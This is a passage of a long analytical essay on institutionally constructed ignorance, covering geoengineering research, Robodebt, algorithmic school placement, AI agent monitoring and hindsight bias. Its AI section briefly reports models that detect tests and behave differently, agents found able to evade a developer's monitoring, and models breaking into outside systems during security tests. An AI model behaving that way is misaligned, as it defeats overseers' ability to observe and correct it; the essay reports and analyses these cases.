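Rayner also took a side here. He helped write the Oxford Principles of 2009, which called for public participation, open publication and independent assessment in geoengineering research, and so were written on the assumption that some research would go ahead. Pielke has tried to take Rayner's ideas about ignorance forward, but he reached a different conclusion about whether to do the research. In *Why I Support a Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering Technologies*, he calls the idea of using the Earth as a testbed "absolutely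 horrible".

### Does refusing research construct ignorance?

At the United Nations Environment Assembly in Nairobi, Switzerland, with Micronesia, Senegal and others, proposed that the UN's environment programme study the current science of geoengineering, who was working on it, its possible effects, and how governments might control it (McLaren 2021, *Clash of Geofutures and the Remaking of Planetary Order*). The countries did not adopt the proposal. In response, the physicist David Keith (2019), who worked on a planned Harvard experiment in the stratosphere, wrote that people "rarely make good decisions by choosing ignorance over knowledge". A second resolution on geoengineering has failed since.

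That study would mostly have gathered what scientists already knew, so blocking it comes closer to keeping out an unknown known than banning an experiment does. But voting against the study doesn't show that a government wanted to avoid its contents. Some delegations thought the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change should do it, and others feared that any UN study would make the technology respectable.

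The Harvard experiment is a clearer case of undone science. Prospect magazine reports that the team planned to launch from Sweden and release calcium carbonate, a common mineral dust. Protests stopped the flights, and the university cancelled the project in 2024 after about a decade.

Refusing to do research creates ignorance only of what the research would have revealed. The two sides therefore disagree about how much anyone can learn without actually cooling the planet.

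Andersson, Hansson and Fridahl, in *Expertise at the Limits of Quantified Risk*, studied what researchers have learned from computer models of geoengineering. Over two years they attended three workshops of the Geoengineering Model Intercomparison Project, in which scientists run the same experiment on different climate models, and interviewed ten participants. The models have corrected some early assumptions. For example, sulphur dioxide released from aircraft would probably form larger particles than sulphur dioxide from a volcano, and these would scatter less light and fall sooner. Early simulations of spraying near the poles suggested that it was inefficient and disturbed rainfall, but later ones found that spraying only in spring could restore sea ice with less disruption.

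The same project shows how a model can mislead. In its simplest experiment, scientists dim the model's sun until this offsets the extra carbon dioxide, without simulating any particles. This is easy to repeat on any climate model, but it cools the tropics too much and is a poor guide to regional rainfall, which matters more to farmers than the global average. Critics say such studies institutionalise ignorance by making some risks prominent and leaving others out, including what rival states might do if one of them started spraying.

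The modellers simulated both the dimmed sun and the particles it stood in for, under identical conditions, to measure the error in the simplification. It would have been displacement if they had kept treating the dimmed sun as the real thing. The critics have a stronger case about the missing politics, because no refinement of a climate model will add it.

Supporters of research answer the charge that models can't measure the risks by saying that a study can succeed by revealing a new uncertainty. As Andersson and colleagues describe it, the modellers want to be trusted for turning unknown unknowns into known unknowns, not for quantifying the danger. This has some merit, because nobody can guard against a risk they haven't thought of. But if reducing uncertainty and finding more of it both count as success, it is hard to say what a failed research programme would look like. The polar simulations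 are a better defence, because they changed which options looked worth considering.

Some ignorance would remain whatever the researchers did. According to Lazard's collection, models disagree about whether rainfall would rise or fall in some regions, partly because the climate fluctuates chaotically. In the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026), which reports on an article by legal, social and natural scientists, the ecologist Wolfgang Cramer says that only full-scale deployment could show how the technology would affect the climate and ecosystems. People would already be living with those effects by the time researchers could observe them.

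Cramer and his co-authors conclude that precaution under international law rules out outdoor experiments and any development of solar geoengineering, but leaves ordinary climate research unrestricted. Under their rule, scientists could still fly instruments through a volcanic plume, but could not release a few kilograms of mineral dust to see how the grains clump together. The rule would therefore create some ignorance about how particular materials behave. Much less knowledge about the monsoon would be lost, because a small release could not reveal effects on it. Supporters of outdoor experiments exaggerate when they describe the rule as a choice of ignorance over knowledge in general. Small experiments do have limits, but opponents overstate them when they infer that there is nothing to learn from such experiments.

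### Whether research creates its own momentum

The other argument against research concerns how people would use it. Critics whom Andersson and colleagues cite expect each step to create demand for the next, because modellers need field data to check their models and small field tests raise questions that only larger ones can answer. Scientists also build careers in the subject. Expertise is concentrated in a few North American and European institutions, while poorer countries, which may have the most to lose, have little say. Governments and oil companies may also treat the prospect of cheap cooling as a reason to delay cutting emissions.

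This last effect is the easiest to test, at least on individuals. In a 2016 experiment, Christine Merk and colleagues found that Germans who had learned about spraying particles into the stratosphere bought more carbon offsets than those who had not, perhaps because the idea alarmed them. The result counts against a simple version of the worry, but a government facing an election and an expensive climate policy may react differently from a person buying offsets.

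The evidence on momentum is mixed too. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs the largest public programme described here, and in 2025 it announced £56.8 million for 22 projects on cooling the climate. It has begun to fund outdoor work on questions that models cannot answer, much as the critics predicted. According to ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling*, five projects include outdoor experiments. The first, which continues earlier work, started in northern Canada in January 2026 and pumps seawater onto Arctic ice, where it freezes and thickens the ice. Another would expose milligrams of mineral dust in the stratosphere inside a container and bring all of it back. British tests of seawater spray would not begin before 2028.

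These steps are small, and ARIA requires an independent environmental assessment, consultation with local people and review by an oversight committee. It publishes the committee's advice and requires research teams to publish their data. The agency says the evidence could lead to a decision not to use the technology. Its programme director, Mark Symes, argues in *Exploring Climate Cooling: a year of progress* (2026) that without independent evidence, somebody might deploy the technology without proper public scrutiny. The best test of momentum would be a discouraging early result, after which the agency would have to choose between stopping and funding a larger trial.

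Private funding is less constrained. *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting* (Hiar, 2026) reports that investors in a start-up called Stardust are betting that governments will one day pay for solar geoengineering. Secrecy in such a company would make the ignorance Rayner describes more likely, because the company could know of a side effect that the governments buying its service did not know about.

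Campaigners have proposed a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, signed by hundreds of researchers, that would bar national agencies from funding development of the technology and ban outdoor experiments. Tennessee, Louisiana and Florida have already passed bans, for other reasons. In the latest session, legislators in 29 states introduced 70 bills, of which one passed, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research*. The paper argues against the bans and attributes many of the bills to the false belief that aircraft trails contain secretly sprayed chemicals. Florida's law forbids releasing substances to change the weather or sunlight, so it would stop a field test but not a computer model.

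Geoengineering has become easier to discuss, though not always in public. In October 2026 more than 250 people from six continents attended a three-day summit on it in Reykjavik. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes the summit as a hesitant debut for a field that most scientists and policymakers once avoided. Two former officials told a workshop in September that American and European policymakers were considering the technology but would not yet say so. If they are right, governments' interest is part of what is being kept out of public debate.

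They are interested because the world will probably warm by more than the 1.5°C limit that is the main goal of the Paris Agreement. The draft decision that countries failed to adopt at the UN climate conference in Antalya in November 2026 acknowledged this. It did so even though negotiators have organised years of work around that limit, which makes the overshoot a good candidate for uncomfortable knowledge. Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh, the lead author of the Amsterdam article, calls the overshoot the most serious argument for the technology, then answers that argument. She may be wrong, but she does not deny or dismiss the overshoot.

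Rayner's categories don't explain much of this dispute, because most of its central facts are unknown to everyone and both sides discuss these unknowns. His idea of a wicked problem explains more. People who see climate change as a problem of too much heat will think a study of particles is urgent, while those who see it as a problem of fossil fuels and unequal power will think the study is irrelevant.

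### An average that created debts

Automated government decisions about individuals fit the idea of uncomfortable knowledge better, because the knowledge left out of the decision is often already on file. Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used a scheme that became known as Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits.

Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a total for the year or for a long period of employment. The scheme divided that total evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. This works for someone with a steady wage. But suppose a woman earns 2,000 dollars in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and truthfully reports no income for the other 13. Her average is 1,000 dollars a fortnight. If her benefit is 500 dollars a fortnight, less 50 cents for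 each dollar she earns above 100, that average would entitle her to only 50 dollars. The scheme would calculate that she was overpaid 450 dollars in each of the 13 fortnights without work, a debt of 5,850 dollars, although she owes nothing.

The department left it to her to prove the average wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. If she did not answer, it could treat the average as her income.

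In 2021 the Federal Court of Australia said the government had unlawfully claimed 1.76 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people under the Robodebt scheme, and that about 381,000 of them had paid 751 million. The government refunded the money and settled a class action for a further 112 million, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another 475 million. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The scheme also cost the government about 565 million dollars more than it saved, according to the Commission's figures.

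Officials had known of the legal problem before the scheme began. The steps by which that knowledge failed to stop it fall under different strategies:

| When | What people did | Closest strategy |
|---|---|---|
| December 2014 to March 2015 | Government lawyers advised that averaging did not fit the law. A briefing told the minister that the law would have to change, but the proposal that reached the cabinet said no change was needed. | Denial, as far as the cabinet was concerned |
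| January 2017 | When recipients complained to the press, the responsible minister used information about individual recipients in the media. | Diversion |
| From March 2017 | Terry Carney, a member of the appeals tribunal, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed its practice. | Dismissal, without stated reasons |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm wrote in a draft that the method was unlawful. Officials never had the draft finalised. | Denial |
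| Throughout | The department used averages in place of people's actual earnings. | Displacement |

The first step is the hardest to classify. Somebody removed the warning between the briefing and the cabinet proposal. If they did so knowingly, they were deceiving ministers, which falls outside Rayner's notion. The ministers who read only the final version were ignorant in his sense. Scott Morrison, then social services minister, had seen the earlier briefing. The Commission found that he allowed the cabinet to be misled by not asking the obvious question of what had changed. He rejects that finding. On the Commission's account, his conduct was closer to wilful blindness, though it would still be hard to show that he believed the scheme was probably illegal.

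The tribunal's ruling and the law firm's draft are better examples, because they show how ordinary procedure can keep knowledge out of decisions. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so when the department did not appeal, it ended one person's debt without creating a precedent that other people could find. A draft is not final advice, so an official who holds one can correctly say that the department has not received advice that the scheme is unlawful.

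The Commission found that the minister, Alan Tudge, had used recipients' information to distract from the scheme's problems and discourage criticism, and called this an abuse of power. Tudge disputed the finding. If the Commission was right, this was a deliberate diversion, which the eight years of work on Danish hospital standards probably was not.

Displacement explains why the other steps mattered. Officials kept raising debts from the average after staff had explained the error. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of her department about it in early 2017. Ordinary use of a proxy would have meant treating the average as a reason to look into a case, as their predecessors often had, and then finding out what the person had earned. Knowledge of the error was available and relevant, and it conflicted with savings the government had already budgeted. Robodebt therefore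 meets all three conditions for uncomfortable knowledge more clearly than the Challenger launch does.

### A school across the river

In 2020, the Swedish city of Gothenburg placed children in schools using an algorithm that measured the distance from home to school in a straight line. A wide river runs through the city, so a school that looked close might be a long journey away, and hundreds of children received places at schools they could not easily reach.

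*When Justice Is Blind to Algorithms* (2024), by Charlotta Kronblad, Anna Essén and Magnus Mähring, describes how the city and the courts kept the algorithm from scrutiny. Essén had also studied the warnings at Karolinska. Kronblad was one of the affected parents and had taken the city to court. The city described the algorithm as only a support for its staff and did not hand over the code. The court expected Kronblad to prove that the system was unlawful, which she could hardly do without seeing the code, and she lost. She has a stake in how people see the case, but the city's own auditors later examined the placements, so the evidence of the straight-line measurement does not depend on her word.

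Calling the algorithm a support tool was a form of dismissal, and the reason was weak unless staff had checked the routes and changed the results. Withholding the code looks more like concealment, because the city's lawyers may have known what it would show.

Parents could also appeal against their own child's placement, which was a remedy for a mistake about one child. But the algorithm had filled every school at once, so moving one child back across the river required a place that another child now had. Only a review of all the placements could correct an error in the distance formula. Individual appeals drew effort away from such a review, and in this they resemble diversion, although nobody needed to intend that effect.

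The Gothenburg code was simple enough to understand, and so is COMPAS, a statistical tool that estimates for American courts how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that COMPAS predicts no better than untrained volunteers and that its maker's trade secrets, not its complexity, keep defendants from inspecting it. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using the scores if they received written warnings about the tool's limits and did not treat a score as decisive.

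The judges in that ruling acknowledged what they did not know and warned their colleagues about it, so none of Rayner's strategies describes the ruling well. The company had the formula, but a trade secret rule kept it from the sentencing judges. Their ignorance was socially constructed in the sense that a different rule would have ended it.

### When monitoring produces evidence

Rost argues that disclosure is no longer enough for the most capable AI systems, because some models can detect tests and behave differently during them. Access to a model's internal workings and training records does not yet solve this. To that extent, the ignorance is not constructed, because nobody has the missing knowledge. But companies also choose how closely to monitor their systems, and the law can make monitoring expensive.

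Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, examine this problem for AI agents, systems that choose their own steps towards a goal and carry them out. If a bank uses one to handle refunds, regulators expect the bank to monitor it and correct its failures, but a detailed log of those failures also records what the bank knew. A bank that monitors less can more easily plead ignorance. Reed and colleagues conclude that regulated firms "will naturally prefer ignorance" when knowledge arrives too late to prevent harm but early enough to establish responsibility.

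The strength of this incentive depends on how many failures monitoring can prevent. Suppose the bank's agent makes 100 serious mistakes a year, each of which could lead to a £10,000 award. If one customer in ten can prove the bank's fault without logs, the bank expects to pay £100,000. If it keeps logs that reveal mistakes only afterwards, and six customers in ten can then prove fault, it expects to pay £600,000. If monitoring also stops 90 of the mistakes in time, it expects to pay £60,000 for the remaining ten. With these invented figures, monitoring saves the bank money only if it prevents more than five mistakes in six, ignoring the cost of the monitoring itself.

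A good monitoring system can pay for itself, unlike a test of the solvent, which did little to reduce the maker's damages. The danger is greatest with agents that act faster than anyone can intervene, because their logs mostly record damage already done.

Lawmakers can weaken the incentive to stay ignorant by making firms responsible whether or not they knew. Reed and colleagues give the example of the Dutch tax authority, whose automated scoring marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected the authority's defence that no human had decided to discriminate and that the model was poorly understood. European data protection law also requires organisations to show that they comply, which is difficult without records. Britain's data protection regulator considers whether an organisation reported its own failures.

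The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to monitor them and keep logs, but it also gives them an incentive to monitor less closely. They must suspend a system when they have reason to think it poses a risk, so an organisation that looks less closely will have fewer reasons to suspend its systems.

Reed and colleagues offer a legal argument but no evidence that any company has behaved this way. They also disclose that Microsoft, which sells AI systems, funded the research. Some evidence comes from a lawsuit that the parents of a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide filed in August 2025 against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They allege that the company's own moderation system had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. Whatever the court decides, the case shows that a company's monitoring can give the people suing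 it their most damaging figures, as Reed and colleagues would expect.

A month later, two former Meta researchers told a US Senate committee that company lawyers had discouraged or blocked research into harm to children using its virtual reality products. Meta denied this and said it had approved many studies of safety and wellbeing. If the researchers are right, the company avoided knowledge for fear of how others would use it. But their testimony was about surveys and interviews, not the monitoring of autonomous AI.

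OpenAI did not visibly measure less in response to the lawsuit. In October 2025 it published an estimate that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. A year later, after three weeks of testing with OpenAI's cooperation, the evaluation group METR reported that agents inside OpenAI could evade the company's monitoring in several ways. When the testing began, nobody was monitoring the training runs in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all such runs of its most capable models. Anthropic, a rival, disclosed between July and September 2026 that its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests.

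These companies have a strong reason to monitor their agents, since a developer that doesn't know what its agents are doing may lose control of them. A bank that buys an agent from another company has less reason to fear losing control and relatively more reason to fear a lawsuit, so the theory may describe customers better than developers. The disclosures are also a biased sample, because a company that chose not to monitor something would have nothing to disclose and would look the same from outside as a company with no problems. METR's finding shows that some training runs went unmonitored, but not whether this was deliberate or because nobody had got round to monitoring them.

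The buyer may also not know about a risk because its supplier hasn't disclosed it. Reed and colleagues list three reasons why a bank might not know about a risk in its AI agent: the developer knows but keeps the information confidential, the developer doesn't know either, or the risk arises only when several companies' products work together. Only the first case is an unknown known, because the developer already has the information.

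### A limit measured in perplexity

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. Each company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which was the idea of their chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

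To calculate it, researchers give a model a passage and record the probability it assigned to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. For n words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. If it gave one correct word a probability of a half and the next an eighth, its perplexity over the two words would be 4. A lower perplexity is better. Perplexity takes little computation to measure and tends to fall as developers train larger models on more text, so it might serve as a speed limit.

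If companies managed a model's perplexity instead of its danger, that would be displacement. This might easily happen, because perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, which is different from what it can do with text. In a 2022 experiment, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next word than even fairly small language models, which could do very little else as well as a person. A company could also make a model much more capable without changing its perplexity, by rewarding it for completing tasks (reinforcement learning).

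Jared Kaplan of Anthropic raised objections of this kind four days after the proposal, arguing that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so it has an interest in which measure the industry adopts. But Kaplan also published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea, which suggests he was not only trying to defeat it.

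This counts against calling the proposal displacement, because the gap between the indicator and the problem was public before any company had agreed to a limit, and nobody had a record of meeting targets to defend. Altman and Brockman may simply have chosen a poor proxy. It would be displacement if companies agreed to a perplexity limit, watched their models become more dangerous through reinforcement learning, and kept citing the limit as proof that they were in control.

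## Whether constructed ignorance can be detected before a failure

The Royal Commission could establish what officials had known about Robodebt because it could compel them to hand over drafts and briefings. By then the government had raised hundreds of thousands of unlawful debts. Anyone trying to detect a similar case before it failed would have to do so without the Commission's powers and without knowing the outcome.

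### What an observer would have to show

Suppose an auditor visits the booking firm in December, three months before the promised date, and suspects that the board is shutting out the truth. She would have to show four things:

1. Somebody in the firm, or close to it, had the knowledge.
2. The knowledge bore on the board's decision.
3. It was absent when the directors deliberated.
4. A threat to the institution explains its absence better than overload, cost or reasonable doubt.

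The auditor can check the first three with emails, interviews and minutes, and none of them requires the project to fail. If the programmers expect to finish in June and the directors vote for March without discussing the June estimate, the board is ignorant in December, even if luck later lets the project finish by March. Minutes may omit what the directors discussed, so she could instead ask each director separately, before the vote, when he expects the system to be finished and why.

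The threat is much harder to prove, because people miss warnings for many ordinary reasons. The economist Thomas Schelling listed several in his foreword to a book about Pearl Harbor, quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018). Everyone may assume somebody else is dealing with the problem. People procrastinate, or disagree for so long that they decide nothing. They also wait until they are certain the moment to act has come, and by then it has usually passed.

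To rule out such reasons, the auditor could look at how the same directors treated other warnings. Suppose they received 40 in two years, all equally well supported and equally easy to check, and 20 of them would have embarrassed the firm. If they followed up only 5 of the embarrassing warnings but 16 of the others, overload is a poor explanation, because an overloaded board should neglect both kinds about equally. In practice she will rarely find 40 comparable warnings, and the embarrassing ones usually cost more to act on.

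### Hindsight

An investigator who arrives after a disaster usually has more documents, but knowing the outcome affects her judgement of what people could have foreseen. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff describes three experiments on this effect in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper.

In the first study, 367 students at two Israeli universities read short descriptions of real events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each description came with four possible outcomes. One group did not learn what had happened. Four other groups each read an extra sentence presenting a different outcome as the true one, so three of them read something false. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the description.

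Fischhoff made 24 comparisons between students who had read that an outcome happened and students who had not been told the result. In every comparison, those who had read the outcome thought it had been more likely. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points, and the odds roughly doubled. In one version, students who had not been told the result gave a British victory a probability of 33.8 per cent, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2 per cent.

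The result that students read also changed which facts they thought were important. The description of the war mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who read that the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 for those who read that the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 for those who read no result. This matters for inquiries because investigators have to pick a few important memos out of thousands.

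Raising an estimate after learning the result can be reasonable, since the result may be evidence about the war. Fischhoff therefore asked 80 other students to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high on average. In another experiment, 94 participants guessed the answers of students who did not know the result, and the participants who knew it guessed 8.7 points too high. A committee has much the same task when it decides what managers should have known.

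FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful replication of the study and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) replicated the effect with 890 participants and found it to be medium-sized, at 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues, in *Hindsight Bias* (2025), tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, though pooling all their comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. The other failed replication also looked at symptoms of depression, and its result is worded almost identically to Seda's, so the two may describe a single sample.

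In his own review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff reports that researchers have found the bias in many experimental and real-world settings. The bias is therefore probably real, even if its size in his original task is uncertain. He also says that warning people about hindsight has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct past perspectives might. An inquiry could try this by giving an outside engineer only the documents from before the accident, mixed with similar documents from projects that went well, and asking which ones seem worrying.

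The same bias affects memory. In early 1972 Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events during President Nixon's upcoming visits to China and the Soviet Union. Weeks or months later, when participants believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had. Interviews conducted years later, like many of those about Macchiarini, are therefore weaker evidence of what people thought at the time than a dated note.

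An Italian court case shows how much can depend on whether constructed ignorance can be detected before a failure. In 2009 an earthquake killed about 300 people in L'Aquila, days after a group of experts had met to discuss a series of tremors. In 2012 a court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison for manslaughter. Bernstein (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward*, attributes the verdict to hindsight, arguing that the court expected the group to have known more than they did. In slides from a talk hosted by the British climate policy research centre CCCEP (2015), the environmental policy analyst David Gee presents the events as a case of false reassurance in which experts dismissed a local scientist's early warning.

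Bernstein and Gee focus on different pieces of knowledge. Nobody knew that a large earthquake was coming, and the local man relied on radon measurements, which seismologists have not found to be a reliable sign. But seismologists did know that they could not rule out a large earthquake. The official who publicly said there was no danger would therefore have been wrong even if no earthquake had followed. In 2014 an appeal court acquitted the scientists and upheld a reduced sentence for the official.

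### Signals and noise before Pearl Harbor

Fischhoff recalls in *Hindsight bias* that Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) strongly influenced his research. Wohlstetter, a historian of military intelligence, asked why the Japanese attack of December 1941 surprised the United States when Americans had much information about Japan's plans. She distinguished signals, which pointed to the attack, from noise, which pointed to something else or to nothing. She wrote that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event but "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings" beforehand.

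Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, American codebreakers had read a Japanese request for the positions of ships there. The request looked damning afterward, but Tokyo was also asking for reports on ships in other ports. According to Stanford University Press's summary of *Pearl Harbor*, different agencies held different pieces of information, and other signals suggested that Japan would advance southward or into Siberia. Bureaucracy also delayed some information, and security rules kept some of it from people who could have used it.

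The scattered agencies and the security rules fit the weaker version of Rayner's thesis, because the same people might have combined the information under different arrangements. But they don't show that the information threatened anyone. The Americans who guarded the decoded messages feared Japan would discover that they had broken its codes, which is a good reason for secrecy even when the secrecy turns out badly.

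Schelling's foreword suggests a view closer to Rayner's. He thought the danger lay in "a poverty of expectations", a routine obsession with a few dangers that are familiar rather than likely. *Roberta Mary (Morgan) Wohlstetter (born 1912)*, an encyclopedia text, mentions a similar reply to Wohlstetter, that what counts as signal or noise depends on the culture and identity of the unit analysing it. If so, one office might file a message as routine while another finds it alarming. An observer could look for such disagreements before an attack, but could not tell from them which office was right.

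### Inquiries see only the failures

Even an investigator with no hindsight bias would get a distorted picture if she studied only disasters. Suppose an agency runs 1,000 projects, and 20 of them have a fatal fault. Someone warns about 90 per cent of the faulty projects and 10 per cent of the sound ones.

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fatal fault** | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| **Sound** | 98 | 882 | 980 |
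| **Total** | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

The managers had received warnings about 116 projects. Of these, 98 were sound and only 18, or about 16 per cent, had a fatal fault. After the 20 failures, inquiries find that somebody had warned about 18 of them, and newspapers ask how the managers could have missed the warnings.

The warnings are still useful. A project with a warning is about eight times as likely to be faulty as the average project, and only about one in 442 projects without a warning is faulty. If an investigation always finds the fault in time to fix it, investigating all 116 projects with warnings saves money when a failure costs more than about six and a half times as much as an investigation. Cancelling all 116 would lose 98 sound projects.

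The agency could also ask a second reviewer to look at the 116 projects that drew a warning. If she is as accurate as whoever gave the first warnings, she will on average flag 16 of the 18 faulty projects and 10 of the 98 sound ones, so about 62 per cent of the projects with two warnings will be faulty. This works only if her mistakes are unrelated to the earlier ones, and a reviewer who relies on the same test data may repeat them.

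If the managers ignored half of all warnings, chosen by coin toss, nine of the failures would follow an ignored warning, and the reports on those nine would look like a pattern of suppression. Nobody would write a report on the 49 ignored warnings that were wrong. Counting ignored warnings among failures therefore doesn't show why managers ignored them. NASA's managers made a related mistake before the Challenger launch when they examined only the flights with damaged O-rings.

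### Counting false alarms

Institutions seldom keep a list of warnings that turned out to be wrong. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the second volume of a project Gee started on hazards that people recognised too late. The first volume, in 2001, contained only missed warnings. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the agency told its contributors to judge each case by the "spirit of the times" and not by hindsight. That addresses hindsight bias, which Fischhoff studied, but not the selection of cases. The editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution and found none of them suitable.

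For the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from four earlier works. They accepted a case only if a government had regulated the supposed risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67 per cent, that the risk did not exist. Four cases passed:

- the American mass vaccination of 1976 against a swine flu epidemic that never came, which caused some deaths
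- regulation of the sweetener saccharin as a possible cause of cancer
- restrictions on irradiating food
- extra planting of maize in 1971 in case a leaf blight returned

Hansen and Tickner judged that the risk was real in about a third of the 88 cases and that the evidence was still inconclusive in another third. Most of the others were alarms that no government had acted on, or measures that reduced one risk while creating another. Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced.

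Their figures do show that lists of false alarms can be unreliable. Some critics included acid rain, for example, although an American government programme found that it had damaged high-altitude spruce and fir forests. But 4 out of 88 is not the rate at which warnings turn out to be wrong. To estimate that rate, researchers would have to start with all warnings, not only the ones that critics later complained about.

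The definition also leaves out many mistaken warnings. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella might be linked to autism. The warning was wrong and led some parents to refuse a vaccine their children needed. Hansen and Tickner do not count this warning because no regulator restricted the vaccine. Leaving it out makes sense in a study of over-regulation, but an estimate of how often warnings are right has to include such cases.

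Another problem is the standard of proof. The chapter grew out of a journal article, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox replied that the article's criteria could label even nonexistent risks as real. For example, he said that Hansen and his colleagues had treated assumptions about how much contaminated soil children swallow as evidence that fears about dioxin were justified. A researcher who requires strong evidence to count a risk as absent but only weak evidence to count it as real will find few false alarms, however many there are.

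The Scientific Alliance, an advocacy group critical of environmental regulation, complained on Cambridge Network's website that the chapter left open whether the alarms about mobile phones and genetically modified crops were false. It said the same of the measles vaccine, but the chapter lists that among the unregulated alarms. The complaint about phones has some merit. The European Environment Agency had issued an early warning about phones and cancer in 2007, so it had an interest in not calling the alarm false. A 2024 review for the World Health Organization concluded that mobile phones probably do not cause brain cancer.

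### When a rejected claim becomes "uncomfortable"

When an institution rejects a claim, the person who made it can reply that the institution found the claim uncomfortable. The inventor of a perpetual motion machine can explain the patent office's refusal this way, and the more firmly the office refuses, the more convincing he finds his explanation.

In *Uncomfortable knowledge*, a tribute to Rayner, the Breakthrough Journal's editors use his term to describe what research on news coverage means for climate advocates. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula studied three decades of American coverage and found that the main outlets had never given climate sceptics much of a platform. They argue that Republican voters became more sceptical in reaction to the prominent liberals who dominated the coverage. The editors accuse environmentalists and their political allies of having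 "invented a conspiracy" when they could not persuade voters.

The finding may well be right, and advocates would have reason to dislike it. But the editors don't show that advocates knew of it and left it out of their planning, or that they lacked good grounds for doubt. Many advocates blamed disinformation funded by fossil fuel companies, and Exxon's 1988 memo about emphasising uncertainty is some evidence for that. A study of news coverage also can't capture what lobbyists told legislators in private. A motive to dislike the finding isn't enough to show that advocates are ignorant when they prefer a rival explanation that has some evidence behind it.

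The climate scientist Judith Curry, who criticizes how her colleagues present their certainty, reposted parts of *Uncomfortable knowledge* on her blog in March 2021 under the heading "On the misuse of science and scientific authority". Her readers could use Rayner's term against scientists they already distrusted, but those scientists could use it against Curry with as much justification.

The same essay criticizes commentators on the Covid pandemic for praising New Zealand and hardly mentioning Vietnam, which had the same mortality rate with far less money. The editors could have tested this by counting articles, but did not. They also had to correct a statement that Sweden and Germany had similar rates of infection and death. Before the correction, someone could have dismissed a reader's correct objection to that comparison by saying that the Swedish figures made her uncomfortable.

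Pielke told experts that they too construct ignorance, and added that how people manage this will determine how well they can prepare for catastrophes. His point also applies to the experts' accusers, who leave things out too. A critic should therefore test his own position as he tests others', for example by stating in advance what would persuade him that a claim of his that others rejected is false.

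### Auditing a model before anyone relies on it

Some tools can find omissions before anything goes wrong. Sensitivity auditing, which Andrea Saltelli and his colleagues developed for mathematical models, builds on two standard techniques. In uncertainty analysis, modellers give each uncertain input a range of values, run the model many times and see how widely the results spread. In sensitivity analysis, they work out which inputs cause most of the spread. If the booking firm's forecast moves by a week when the time for testing varies but by three months when the supplier's delivery varies, the directors should ask about the supplier.

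Auditors go further and question the choice of inputs and of the model itself. *Sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023) sets out seven rules and applies them to PISA, the test of 15-year-olds that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses to rank countries' schools. Seventy-nine countries took part in 2018.

| Rule | What it turned up in PISA |
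|---|---|
| Check for mathematics used as rhetoric | A document for the European Commission claimed that higher scores would raise economic growth by a calculable amount |
| Hunt for assumptions | The test assumes that pupils everywhere need the same skills, and ignores differences in what countries teach |
| Look for hidden or exaggerated uncertainty | The organisers report only the standard error, though some countries had excluded more than 5 per cent of eligible pupils |
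| Find the sensitive assumptions before critics do | Researchers' calls to test how far the rankings depend on such choices went unanswered |
| Aim for transparency | Outsiders lacked the data to do this testing themselves |
| Do the right sums, not just the sums right | The test treats education mainly as a means to economic growth |
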